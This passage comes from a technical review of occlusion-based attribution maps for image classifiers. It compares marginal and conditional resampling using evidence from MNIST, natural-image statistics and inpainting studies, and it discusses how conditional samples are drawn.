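Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, and the two methods give curves of different shapes, so these curves don't establish which kind of image has the stronger dependence. They are still evidence against the idea that digits are obviously the easy case. They also mean that the bound on the gap gives no general guarantee for a patch in the middle of a digit.

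### How well the other pixels predict a missing one

A more direct test is to delete pixels and try to restore them. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) randomly deleted between 20 and 80 per cent of the pixels in MNIST images and filled them in by several methods. Mean filling uses only each missing pixel's average value over all images. DIMV and missForest predict the pixel from others in the same image, DIMV with a Gaussian model and missForest with random forests (collections of decision trees). The table gives the mean squared errors.

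| Pixels missing | Mean filling | DIMV | missForest | Variance missForest leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 | under 15% |
| 40% | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 | about 22% |
| 60% | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.004 | about 31% |
| 80% | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.011 | about 65% |

We calculated the last column ourselves. The expected squared error of mean filling is the variance of the pixels, so dividing another method's error by it gives the share of the variance that the method can't explain. These shares are approximate because the published errors have only three decimals. Pixels that are always black add nothing to either error, so the shares describe only the pixels that vary.

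With 40 per cent of the pixels missing, the remaining ones explain more than three-quarters of the variance. Two Gaussian variables would need a correlation of about 0.88 to match that. MNIST pixels aren't Gaussian, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the dependence, but it isn't weak. DIMV, which uses only means and correlations, does nearly as well as the forests when most pixels are missing. Much of the dependence is therefore linear.

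Vo and colleagues also show that using the other pixels can increase the error. With 80 per cent of pixels missing, two of the methods they tested had larger errors than mean filling: 0.027 for SOFT-IMPUTE, which models the images as combinations of a few patterns, and 0.020 for GAIN, which uses a generative network.

Scattered missing pixels are easier to reconstruct than a missing patch. A pixel has eight neighbours, and on average more than six of them are still visible when 20 per cent of pixels are missing at random, and one or two when 80 per cent are missing. A pixel in the middle of a 10 by 10 occlusion window has no visible neighbours, and the nearest visible pixel is about five pixels away, more than the width of most strokes.

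Dupont and Suresha (2019) study a problem closer to occlusion in *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs*. They hid irregular blobs of black-and-white MNIST digits and trained a network to draw the hidden pixels one at a time, sampling each from a distribution that depends on the visible pixels and those already drawn. In one example, the visible strokes could belong to a 3, 5 or 8, but after the network has drawn some of the missing pixels, only 5 remains plausible.

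In another example, the visible pixels come from a 7, yet the network completes them plausibly as many other digits. The completions still fit the visible strokes, so their variety doesn't show that the pixels are independent. The visible pixels restrict where the ink can go even when they don't determine the digit. Because several digits can fit, conditional resampling won't always restore the classifier's original prediction, and a region can score high under it.

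Dupont and Suresha's samples are good but not perfect draws from the conditional distribution. For each of 100 partly hidden MNIST images, they drew eight completions and ranked them, together with the real image, from most to least probable under the network. The real image ranked 1.62 out of 9 on average, which they take as a sign that the network assigns high probability to real images. If the samples were perfect, the real image would be interchangeable with them and its average rank would be 5. The network therefore assigns a typical completion a lower probability than the real image.

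### Shapley values on digits

The strongest evidence that the dependence matters for explanations comes from *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, in which Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in general that explanations should use only realistic inputs. Their opening figure shows a black-and-white MNIST digit, a subset of its pixels to keep, and five images that take the other pixels from a randomly chosen digit. Marginal resampling feeds the classifier images like these to compute a Shapley value. They look like fragments of two digits mixed together.

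They trained a fully connected network on black-and-white MNIST, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy on test images. They compared three ways to obtain removed-region scores. The first averages the network's outputs over splices. The second draws conditional fills from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. The third trains another network to predict the classifier's output on the full image from the visible pixels alone, so it needs no fills.

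Frye and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between each score and the classifier's output on the full image, averaged over test images, all ten classes, and sets of visible pixels drawn with the Shapley weights. The error was 0.0448 for splicing, 0.0257 for the autoencoder and 0.0121 for the second network. For a confident classifier, a method that ignored the image and gave each digit a probability of 0.1 would have an error of about 0.09, so splicing removes only about half of that error.

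These numbers also tell us something about the gap, although the paper does not report it. Let $\hat v$ be any score that depends only on the visible pixels. Because the conditional score is the average output given those pixels, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-v_{\text{cond}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v - v_{\text{cond}})^2\big].$$

No method can avoid the first part, because the visible pixels do not fully determine the output. For splicing, the second part is the mean squared gap. The second network's total error is 0.0121, so the unavoidable part is no larger than that. Splicing's total error is 0.0448, so its mean squared gap is at least 0.0448 − 0.0121 = 0.0327, and its root-mean-square gap is at least 0.18.

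A typical gap of at least 18 percentage points is large, especially because the average includes digits to which the classifier gives almost no probability. The calculation assumes that each splicing score averages over many splices, since random noise from using only a few would inflate the error. The same subtraction gives a typical error of at least 12 percentage points for the autoencoder's scores, so conditional fills from a generative network can also be noticeably inaccurate.

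This gap applies to the sets of pixels that a Shapley value uses. The Shapley weights make every number of visible pixels equally likely, so on average half the pixels are missing, scattered over the whole image. Occlusion with one small window removes far fewer pixels, so its gap could be much smaller, but this experiment does not measure it.

The attribution maps differ too. Frye and colleagues explained randomly drawn test digits with splicing and with the second network. The conditional maps show the pen strokes clearly and highlight a few important areas beside them. The marginal maps are fainter and spread over the whole digit, although the scores in both add up to the same total. This comparison is by eye, and a map that looks more like a digit isn't necessarily more faithful to the classifier. The average contributions at different numbers of visible pixels are more informative. With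 splicing, most of a pixel's score comes from cases in which nearly all the other pixels are original, whereas with conditional scores a pixel makes a difference when far fewer others are visible.

Vo and colleagues also report Shapley values on MNIST. With 20 per cent of the pixels missing, the mean squared error relative to the values on complete data is 0.021 after mean filling and 0.005 after missForest. However, they filled in the data before training the classifier, so each error comes from comparing explanations of two different models and doesn't isolate the effect of the fill on the explanation of a fixed classifier.

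### Removing one superpixel at a time

Blücher and colleagues' comparison is the closest to ordinary occlusion, and its result looks much more favourable to marginal resampling. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST to 97.8 per cent accuracy and calibrated its outputs so that they could serve as probabilities. They then divided each digit into about 50 superpixels of about 16 pixels each and removed them one at a time.

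Their marginal imputer copies the superpixel from a random training image. Their conditional imputer passes the image repeatedly through a variational autoencoder and restores the visible pixels after each pass, so the removed pixels gradually come to fit them. They mapped the same four digits with both imputers, using 600 fills, and describe the results as "qualitatively very similar". They don't quantify this similarity, although elsewhere in the paper they use cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps, to see how quickly a map settles as the number of classifier runs grows. They leave a detailed comparison of the imputers to future work.

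The colour scales on the marginal maps appear to cover a wider range, which would mean that the scores differ more in size than in pattern. One would expect this if marginal fills disturb the classifier more than conditional fills do. The sample fills from the autoencoder are also more realistic and less varied.

The marginal and conditional imputers differ more clearly when Blücher and colleagues measure interactions. An interaction is the part of the effect of removing two superpixels together that their separate effects do not explain. The most important pairs are the same under both imputers, but the conditional maps are sharper. On a 4 and a 9, only the marginal maps contain interactions with the background.

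Their other image data are photographs of birds from the CUB-200-2011 collection, which they classified with a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They again found similar patterns on five randomly chosen images, but the marginal scores were less concentrated on the bird. The alternative to marginal resampling here was to paint the whole superpixel with one colour picked at random from those in the photograph. This is a weak alternative because the fill depends on the image but ignores what lies next to the superpixel. We therefore can't use the comparison to judge how marginal resampling differs from realistic conditional fills on photographs.

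None of these studies reports the gap itself for a single region removed from a digit.

### Why marginal fills may still work

Suppose a region is black in the digit we want to explain and in 90 per cent of all digit images. Then 90 per cent of marginal fills leave the image unchanged. If black is at least as likely given the surrounding pixels, conditional fills change the image no more often, so the two scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points. In a photograph, by contrast, almost every marginal fill changes the image and leaves visible edges.

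The size of the replaced region also matters. Replacing one of 50 superpixels removes about 2 per cent of the image and leaves most of each stroke in place. Frye and colleagues' marginal scores are informative mainly when few pixels come from another image, which suggests that a digit classifier still works with small splices.

The task may also keep the gap small despite the dependence. A classifier that only has to choose between ten digits can ignore a small stray mark, as long as the mark doesn't turn the digit into another one. This explanation is plausible, but we know of no experiment that separates it from the effect of the black background.

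None of these conditions requires the pixels to be independent, and each can fail on MNIST. A larger window removes whole strokes, a region in the centre contains ink in many images, and some black areas matter a great deal. For example, in the maps of Blücher and colleagues, the empty spaces that distinguish a 4 and a 5 score high. A stroke across the open top of a 4 makes it look like a 9. Marginal fills will sometimes put such a stroke there, and how often conditional fills do so depends on the rest of the digit.

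### How a black fill turns an 8 into a 3

On MNIST, a black fill can be evidence for another digit, even though black seems the natural choice because it is the colour of the background. Black also means that there is no ink. If we cover the left side of both loops of an 8 with black, a 3 remains.

Suppose the classifier gives the original image a 0.98 probability of being an 8, and the visible right-hand side fits an 8 and a 3 equally well. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the three fills could then differ.

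| Fill for the left side | Probability of 8 after removal | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.02 | 11.2 bits |
| Marginal | 0.15 | 8.1 bits |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 5.6 bits |

Conditional fills complete the image as an 8 half the time, so the classifier's average output reflects real uncertainty about the digit. Marginal fills come from all ten digits. Some are blank and produce a 3, while others contain strokes that don't meet the visible ones. The black fill always produces a 3 and gives the region twice as many bits as conditional resampling does. It measures how well the left side distinguishes an 8 from a 3, which may be useful to know but isn't the effect of not knowing what the region contained.

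If the window were slightly smaller and left the ends of the missing strokes visible, conditional fills would usually reconnect them. The probability of an 8 might then stay at 0.9, and the region would score only 2.4 bits. A black fill would still leave something close to a 3.

The filled image looks like an ordinary 3, unlike a photograph with black squares, and the classifier correctly labels it as a 3. Checking whether filled images look realistic would therefore not reveal the problem.

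A black fill gives the open top of a 4 a score of zero because that region is already black. Random fills can show that the classifier relies on it.

### In what sense marginal resampling is harmless on digits

Marginal and conditional resampling do not, in general, give the same scores on handwritten digits. For the sets of pixels that enter a pixel-level Shapley value, the typical gap between the scores is at least 18 percentage points. The scores are the same for the border and may be nearly the same for a small region elsewhere, depending on the region and the classifier.

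It is unclear whether the two methods rank the regions in the same order. The maps look similar, which suggests that the highest-scoring regions often coincide, but comparing four digits by eye isn't enough to tell how often two regions swap places in the ranking.

The evidence best supports the weakest claim, that marginal and conditional resampling usually lead to the same broad conclusion about which parts of the digit matter when one small superpixel is removed at a time. This may not hold for Shapley values. Frye and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds of resampling, whereas Blücher and colleagues report that Shapley values over their superpixels broadly agreed with their one-at-a-time maps under either imputer. A typical Shapley term leaves out about half the image in both studies, so the amount removed can't by itself explain the disagreement. The results may differ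 because Frye and colleagues treat every pixel as a separate feature, so their splices mix two digits pixel by pixel, while a superpixel keeps a piece of stroke intact.

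## What goes wrong with marginal resampling on natural images?

Copying a patch from one photograph into another almost always changes the picture. How much this distorts an attribution map depends on how strongly a photograph's pixels depend on one another and on how the classifier's output changes when a patch doesn't match its surroundings.

### How well the surroundings predict a missing pixel

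*The statistics of natural images* (Ruderman, 1994) measured the dependence between pixels in photographs of New Jersey woodland. Ruderman used log light intensity, relative to each image's average, and predicted single pixels from their neighbours. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a share of the pixels' standard deviation.

| Known pixels | Prediction error | Variance explained |
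|---|---|---|
| One vertical neighbour | nearly 70% | about 51% |
| Eight nearest neighbours | about 50% | about 75% |
| Nearest and next-nearest neighbours | 45% | about 80% |

We calculated the last column as one minus the square of the error. A single neighbour predicts the pixel about as well as a correlation of 0.7 allows. Eight neighbours explain about three-quarters of the variance. When 40 per cent of an MNIST digit's pixels are missing, the remaining pixels explain a similar share. The two experiments differ in many ways, but they give no reason to think photographs are far more predictable than digits.

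The correlation between pixels falls slowly with distance. Ruderman estimates one pixel from another $d$ pixels away by multiplying the known pixel's deviation from the average by a slope proportional to $d^{-0.31}$. The slope is about 0.7 for adjacent pixels, about 0.4 at 5 pixels (the distance from the centre of a 10 by 10 window to the nearest visible pixel), and about 0.3 at 16 pixels.

Pixels in the same patch of a natural image tend to be bright or dark together. When Ruderman averaged blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, the averages varied about half as much as single pixels did. If the pixels had been independent, the averages would have varied one thirty-second as much.

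Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, found much stronger dependence in a collection of about 4,000 photographs. The logarithm of intensity had a standard deviation of 0.79, but the difference between horizontally adjacent pixels had one of only 0.26. Together these imply a correlation of

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{0.26^2}{2 \times 0.79^2} \approx 0.95.$$

Many of the photographs in this collection include sky, which is smooth, whereas Ruderman photographed woods full of leaves and branches and avoided pictures of sky or ground alone. This probably explains much of the difference. The strength of the dependence varies between collections, so a figure from one can't represent them all.

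Huang and Mumford also estimated the mutual information between adjacent pixels at 1.80 bits, or about 1.25 nats. For a single removed pixel and one neighbour, this makes our bound on the average gap 79 per cent of the classifier's output range. The bound is at least as loose for a whole patch, so it cannot rule out a large gap for photographs like these.

Pixels in these photographs remain correlated at long range. The mean squared difference between two pixels up to 200 pixels apart stayed below about 0.8, whereas it would be 2 × 0.79², or 1.25, if they were uncorrelated. That implies a correlation of at least 0.36. The photographs are 1,536 pixels wide, so shrinking them to the 224 pixels that many image networks accept would reduce a distance of 200 pixels to about 29. A window of 10 by 10 pixels is small by comparison, so much of the picture around it helps to predict its contents.

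### What correlation leaves out

Correlation describes how brightness at one point varies with brightness at another, but it describes edges poorly. Photographs contain edges because opaque objects hide what lies behind them.

The dead leaves model shows why. It builds an image by stacking opaque shapes of random size, position and texture, like leaves on a forest floor. Pixels that fall on the same shape are correlated, and pixels on different shapes are independent. Pitkow (2010), in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, writes the distribution of a set of pixel intensities $I$ as a weighted sum over every way $m$ of dividing the pixels among objects:

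$$P(I) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(I \mid m).$$

Suppose a missing pixel lies between a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 and a light one of 0.8, and the average brightness is 0.5. A Gaussian model fitted to the correlations gives a distribution centred on 0.5 for the missing pixel. In the dead leaves model, the pixel most likely belongs to the same object as one of its neighbours, so its value is probably near 0.2 or near 0.8. Both models give the same average value, so a linear classifier would return the same average score for either. But a network that responds to edges would treat a sharp boundary very differently from a grey strip between two objects.

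In real photographs too, most adjacent pixels are nearly equal and a small number differ sharply. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur, and for the differences between adjacent pixels it would be 3 if brightness followed a Gaussian model. Huang and Mumford measured about 17, though they warn that a few outliers can change this number a great deal.

Texture adds another kind of dependence. Ruderman describes photographs as having some flat regions and others full of contrast. If the area around a missing patch has high contrast, the patch probably does too, even when we can't predict which of its pixels are bright. Two regions can therefore have similar contrast even if their pixel values are uncorrelated. A patch of gravel pasted into a lawn can have the right average brightness but the wrong texture.

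It is less clear how much information this adds. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) compared filters tuned to edges with a random set of filters that only remove correlations, and the edge filters removed just 3 per cent more redundancy. But they also found that a simple two-parameter model fitted the photographs better than the model behind the edge filters. In the simpler model, the filter outputs are uncorrelated but still dependent, since they tend to be large or small in magnitude together. Edge filters leave this dependence in place, so the 3 per cent doesn't include all the dependence that correlation misses.

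Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, found that correlations among three pixels add only 4 per cent to the redundancy. But three pixels are too few to show a texture or the outline of an object. In a 1987 experiment recounted by Ruderman, Kersten asked people to guess the value of a missing pixel from the rest of an everyday image. Kersten estimated from their guesses that the rest of the image accounts for 65 per cent of a pixel's entropy. In Ruderman's woodland images, a single adjacent pixel accounts for about 10 per cent.

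A dependence between pixels can matter even if it amounts to few bits, as long as the classifier responds to it. Zintgraf and colleagues note that the first layer of a convolutional network contains simple filters such as edge detectors.

### The ostrich and the saxophone

Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional resampling on ImageNet photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone, both of which the convolutional network GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. They used their usual windows of 10 by 10 pixels and ten draws. For marginal resampling, they filled the windows with patches copied from other images, and for conditional resampling, they used samples from a Gaussian model of 14 by 14 pixel patches.

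The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. On the saxophone photograph, the marginal map also gave high importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues report that conditional maps tended to be more specific throughout their experiments, and they used only conditional resampling for the rest of the paper. In an earlier version, they showed marginal and conditional maps for GoogLeNet, AlexNet and VGG, with 20 fills per window, and again described the conditional maps as generally sharper.

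This is what one would expect from the statistics of photographs, and it agrees with the bird photographs of Blücher and colleagues, where the marginal scores were also less concentrated on the bird. But it is weak evidence, because Zintgraf and colleagues chose the published examples from a small set to show a range of behaviour. They call the examples quite representative, and an appendix shows 34 randomly chosen images, but it compares their method only with sensitivity maps, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and includes no marginal maps. Readers therefore can't tell how often the difference seen on the saxophone occurs.

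No one scored the maps for correctness either. A map that closely follows the object looks better, but the classifier may well be using the background. In the same paper, AlexNet's map of a hot-air balloon gives weight to the sky, which Zintgraf and colleagues take as a sign that AlexNet relies more on context than the other two networks do. If they are right, a map confined to the balloon would be wrong for AlexNet.

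The comparison may also understate the difference between marginal and conditional resampling. The Gaussian model was conditioned on only a two-pixel-wide frame around each window, so it could not use the shape of the saxophone or the layout of the scene. Zintgraf and colleagues expect better generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further.

All three networks are from the early years of deep learning, and more recent ones may react differently to patches from other photographs. Jain and colleagues found that vision transformers tolerate missing patches, but they deleted the patches' tokens, so their result doesn't show how transformers react to patches from another photograph.

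### Lost information and foreign content

Marginal resampling can give a region a high score either because the fill removes information that conditional resampling would have restored from the surrounding pixels, or because the fill adds something that changes the classifier's output.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier labels a photograph of an airliner in a clear blue sky "airliner" with a probability of 0.90. We remove a square of empty sky well away from the aircraft. Conditional fills replace it with more blue sky, so the output stays at 0.90 and the square scores zero. Marginal fills replace it with pieces of other photographs. One in ten of these pieces is a similar blue, and another one in ten shows a dog's face.

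The first classifier treats blue surroundings as evidence for an airliner. Its output stays at 0.90 for the blue fills and drops to 0.80 for all the others. Its average output is 0.81, which gives the square a weight of evidence of 1.1 bits.

The second classifier is unaffected by the background colour but strongly affected by faces. Its output for "airliner" is 0.90 for nine fills in ten, but falls to almost zero when the fill shows the dog. The average is again 0.81, and the square scores the same 1.1 bits.

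The marginal map looks the same for both classifiers, but the scores mean different things. The first classifier does use the blue of the sky, and the conditional score doesn't show this because the rest of the sky supplies the same evidence. The second classifier doesn't use the patch at all. Its score comes from resampled patches that contain a dog, although the photograph doesn't, so it is misleading whatever the explanation is for.

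With ten fills per window, about a third of the windows get no dog among their fills by chance and score zero, while others get two and score 1.8 bits. Averaging over overlapping windows leaves a haze of roughly one bit over the whole sky, and using more fills makes the haze smoother but doesn't remove it.

The attribution's sign can also reverse. If we explain the output for "dog" on the same photograph, the pasted face raises that output, so the empty sky appears to be evidence against a dog.

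A fill can disturb the classifier even if it contains no recognisable object, because its border is conspicuous too. We can estimate how conspicuous from Huang and Mumford's figures. Adjacent pixels in an intact photograph typically differ by about 25 per cent in intensity. Two pixels from unrelated photographs, adjusted to the same average brightness, typically differ by √2 × 0.79 ≈ 1.12 in log intensity, or a factor of about three. A few strong edges raise the 25 per cent figure, and most adjacent pixels differ by much less, so the border of a pasted patch stands out even more than this comparison suggests.

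Because a patch tends to be bright or dark as a whole, the brightness steps at many of the 40 adjacent pixel pairs along the border of a 10 by 10 patch also go in the same direction, which creates a square outline.

Zintgraf and colleagues' maps can't show why the predictable pixels in the saxophone photograph scored high. GoogLeNet may have used those pixels, with their neighbours supplying the same evidence, or the pasted patches may have changed its output by introducing edges and objects. Telling these apart would require the outputs for individual fills, which the paper doesn't report.

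### Replacing grey and blurred fills with inpainting

Much larger experiments have tested the related question of whether realistic fills give better maps than crude ones. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the fill in three attribution methods with the output of DeepFill-v1, a network trained to complete images with missing parts, and left the rest of each method unchanged. The original fills were grey in two of the methods and blurred in the third, and a separate test also included random noise. None of these fills was a patch from another photograph, so the study doesn't measure the error of marginal resampling, but it does show how a classifier reacts when a fill clashes with its surroundings.

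One of their examples is a photograph of a freight car, which the classifier identified with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, but was 0.840 when the same square was inpainted. The inpainting completed the car from what was still visible, so the covered part scores close to zero, compared with about 3 bits with the grey fill.

They then left the car in place and greyed out regions of the background, and the probability fell to 0.003. Inpainting the same regions gave 0.898. The grey shapes are a more likely cause of the drop than the loss of the real background, since an invented background worked just as well. Taken alone, the grey result might suggest that the classifier depended almost entirely on the background.

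Agarwal and Nguyen found similar evidence in 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They placed a 53 by 53 patch outside the box that marks the object. A grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04. Lost context could account for part of the difference, because inpainting restores some of it. But a grey patch far from the object was enough to lower the output, and this spreads importance into the background around the object.

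For the main comparison, they tested three methods on 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. A separate ResNet-50 classified each set. The first method slides a grey 29 by 29 patch over the image. The second is LIME with 50 superpixels, also filled with grey. The third, MP2, is their simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small region that removes the prediction when blurred.

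They scored the maps in three ways, and lower is better in each. Localization error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the highlighted pixels does not match the object's true box. The deletion score measures how much of the class probability remains as the highest-ranked pixels are set to zero step by step. The saliency score is based on cropping the image to the highlighted area, and it is lower when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. These are the results on ImageNet, with the original fill first and inpainting second.

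| Method | Localization error | Deletion score | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.119 → 0.116 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| Baseline without an explanation | 39.7% | 0.208 | 0.329 |

Every change is an improvement, but the sizes vary a lot. For MP2, the gain in localization is about seven photographs in 2,000. The grey sliding patch localizes worse than the baseline, which takes the whole image as the box. It is unclear whether the inpainted version does better than that baseline, because Agarwal and Nguyen give it as 39.7 per cent in one place and 38.56 per cent in another.

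The deletion scores are the more persuasive result. Inpainting lowered them for all three methods on both datasets, even though the test sets pixels to zero, which is itself a crude constant fill and might be expected to favour maps made with grey patches. On Places365, the grey sliding patch scored 0.256, worse than a random map at 0.215, and inpainting lowered its score to 0.194. Agarwal and Nguyen say that MP2 with inpainting did best on this test, but in their own results LIME with inpainting had the better (lower) score on both datasets.

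The localization and saliency metrics have the same weakness as judging maps by eye. A map scores well on localization if it marks the object, and on saliency if it marks a compact area that the classifier recognises by itself. If the classifier relies on context, an accurate map would score badly.

The study also tested how stable the maps are when a user changes an arbitrary setting, such as the patch width or LIME's random seed. Inpainting usually made them more stable. The classifier gave about 20 per cent of LIME's greyed-out images one of three labels (jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom), much like the crossword puzzle predictions that Jain and colleagues saw. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

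Inpainting did not help in every case. LIME's saliency score hardly changed on either dataset, perhaps because large superpixels highlight much the same area whatever fills them. For the sliding patch, inpainting made no clear difference to how consistently the maps ranked pixels across patch widths. LIME was more stable with grey fills than with inpainting on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. Adding the inpainter to the original Meaningful Perturbation didn't make its maps more accurate, so Agarwal and Nguyen built MP2.

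Judging by classification accuracy, noise removed objects more thoroughly than inpainting did. In one test, researchers cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and gave the results to Inception-v3, a convolutional network. Its accuracy fell from 92.3 per cent on the originals to 26.4 per cent with blurred fills, 13.3 per cent with grey, 8.9 per cent with inpainting and 4.4 per cent with noise. Blurred and grey fills leave the bird's outline visible. Noise may also have stopped the network from using the background, and a bird's habitat is real evidence about its species, so the lower figure doesn't make noise the better fill.

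Inpainting quality also depends on which part of the image is missing. DeepFill-v1 could usually replace a bird with convincing background, but when only the bird remained, it filled the space around it with stray feathers and beaks. FIDO-CA, an earlier attribution method that uses the same inpainter, needs it to fill in missing backgrounds. Its localization error on ImageNet was 27.9 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for MP2 with inpainting.

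## How are conditional samples drawn, and how good must they be?

The exact distribution of a photograph's removed pixels given the remaining ones is unknown, so every conditional attribution map relies on a model of $p(x_R \mid x_S)$, and errors in the model carry over into the map. The available models range from a Gaussian formula to image generators that take several seconds per fill.

### A Gaussian model of small patches

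Zintgraf and colleagues made conditional sampling manageable with two assumptions. They assumed that a pixel depends mainly on a small neighbourhood, so the sampler can ignore the rest of the image. They also assumed that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image, so one model can be used at every position.

For a removed window of 10 by 10 pixels, the sampler uses a 14 by 14 patch, with the window as close to its middle as the image's edges allow. Away from the edges, the known pixels form a ring two pixels wide around the window. With three colour values per pixel, the window has 300 values and the ring has 288. In the first version of their work, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance of all 588 values from about 25,000 ImageNet patches.

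Let $x_B$ be the values in the ring, and split the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ into the parts that belong to the window ($R$) and the ring ($B$). Given the ring, the window also has a Gaussian distribution, with

$$\mu_{R\mid B} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\,(x_B - \mu_B), \qquad \Sigma_{R\mid B} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{BR}.$$

The first formula shifts the window's mean colours according to how far the ring's colours are from their own mean. The second gives the covariance that remains once the ring is known. Each fill is the shifted mean plus Gaussian noise with this covariance.

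The ring's values appear in the first formula but not in the second, so the fills vary by the same amount in a clear sky as on a gravel path. With Huang and Mumford's figures of 0.79 for the standard deviation of log intensity and 0.95 for the correlation between neighbours, a Gaussian model conditioned on one neighbour leaves a spread of $0.79\sqrt{1-0.95^2} \approx 0.25$, or roughly 25 per cent in brightness. Conditioning on a ring of 96 pixels reduces the spread, especially near the window's border, but it is still a compromise between smooth and rough photographs, so the fills have faint blotches in a clear sky and are too smooth on gravel.

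The second assumption can also fail, because a pixel's likely values can depend on its position. Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to brain scans aligned to a common shape, so a given position always shows roughly the same part of the brain. They divided the scans into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 cells and also conditioned on the cell, which made the maps slightly easier to interpret. Position also matters in images of handwritten digits, where a pixel near the border is almost always black.

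The Gaussian sampler takes little compute, because a program can calculate the matrices once and reuse them for every window with the same ring. Nearly all the time goes to the classifier, which has to run 462,250 times for one map (46,225 window positions with ten draws each). Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20 to 70 minutes per image in 2017, which works out to 3 to 9 milliseconds per run. Marginal resampling needs just as many runs, so the Gaussian sampler takes hardly any longer. Moving the window five pixels at a time instead of one would cut the total to about 18,500 runs.

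### Inpainting networks

An inpainting network, which learns to fill in missing parts of images, can use far more of the picture than a narrow ring around the gap. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combined such a network with a different way of choosing what to remove. Its method, FIDO, assigns each pixel a probability of being kept. It repeatedly draws a random mask from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities to find the smallest set of original pixels that preserves the class score. The final probabilities form the attribution map.

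FIDO takes about a minute per image on one graphics card, but it needs the classifier's gradients, and its map doesn't show weights of evidence.

Chang and colleagues also tried the opposite search, for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. It produced more spurious marks, and they suspect the search is too easy because there are many ways to raise the probability of any of the other 999 classes.

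They compared six fills on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a ResNet classifier. The strongest was CA-GAN, the inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used under the name DeepFill-v1. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Fill | Localization error | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
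| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No explanation, central box | 46.9% | 0.414 |

CA-GAN had by far the best saliency score and the worst localization error. Its maps mark small regions that the classifier can recognise on their own, such as a bird's head, and a box around the head doesn't match a box around the whole bird. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that localization is the wrong test. But apart from CA-GAN, no fill scored better on saliency than a box covering the middle half of every image, and simply averaging nearby pixels gave the best localization.

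They also removed random pixels from 1,000 images and found that the classifier kept a higher probability for the correct class after filling with the autoencoder or CA-GAN than after the cruder fills. These fills therefore disturb the classifier less, but the test can't establish that they follow the conditional distribution, because an inpainter that always restored the original object would get the best result even where the visible pixels left doubt about what was there.

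### One good fill or many

Chang and colleagues write the fill as a draw from a distribution, but CA-GAN always returns the same fill for the same image and mask. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that this isn't sampling, which is needed because the score with the region removed is an average over the possible fills.

Suppose the surroundings leave a 70 per cent chance that a hidden patch contains a dog's muzzle and a 30 per cent chance that it contains a toy covering the muzzle. The classifier's output for "dog" is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the original photograph shows the muzzle and also gets 0.9, a network that always fills the patch with the more likely content gives it a score of zero. The correct average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the patch should score 2.2 bits.

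Yi and colleagues also criticised the Gaussian sampler. In one photograph, the classifier VGG19 gave "ptarmigan" a probability of 0.44. Filling the background with Gaussian samples lowered it to 0.16, while filling the bird lowered it only to 0.19. Measured as weight of evidence, the background would score 2.0 bits and the bird 1.7. The Gaussian fill itself probably caused the background's drop, because the probability barely changed when a better sampler filled the same area. This is a single example, chosen to show the problem.

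The better sampler was their own PatchSampler, a stack of convolutional layers that they trained on ImageNet to predict an 8 by 8 patch from the 24 by 24 area around it. For each missing pixel and colour channel, it gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values. These probabilities can be concentrated on a few values in a clear sky and spread over many on gravel. They can also have two peaks, one for a dark object and one for a light background, where a Gaussian would peak at the grey between them.

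Yi and colleagues describe PatchSampler as a model of the joint distribution of the patch, but nothing in their description of the network makes one drawn pixel depend on another. If two neighbouring pixels are equally likely to be both dark or both light, and never differ, drawing them separately gives them different values half the time. The fills may therefore contain speckle that a true conditional sample would not. Dupont and Suresha's network for digits avoids this by drawing the pixels one after another, which requires a separate step for every pixel.

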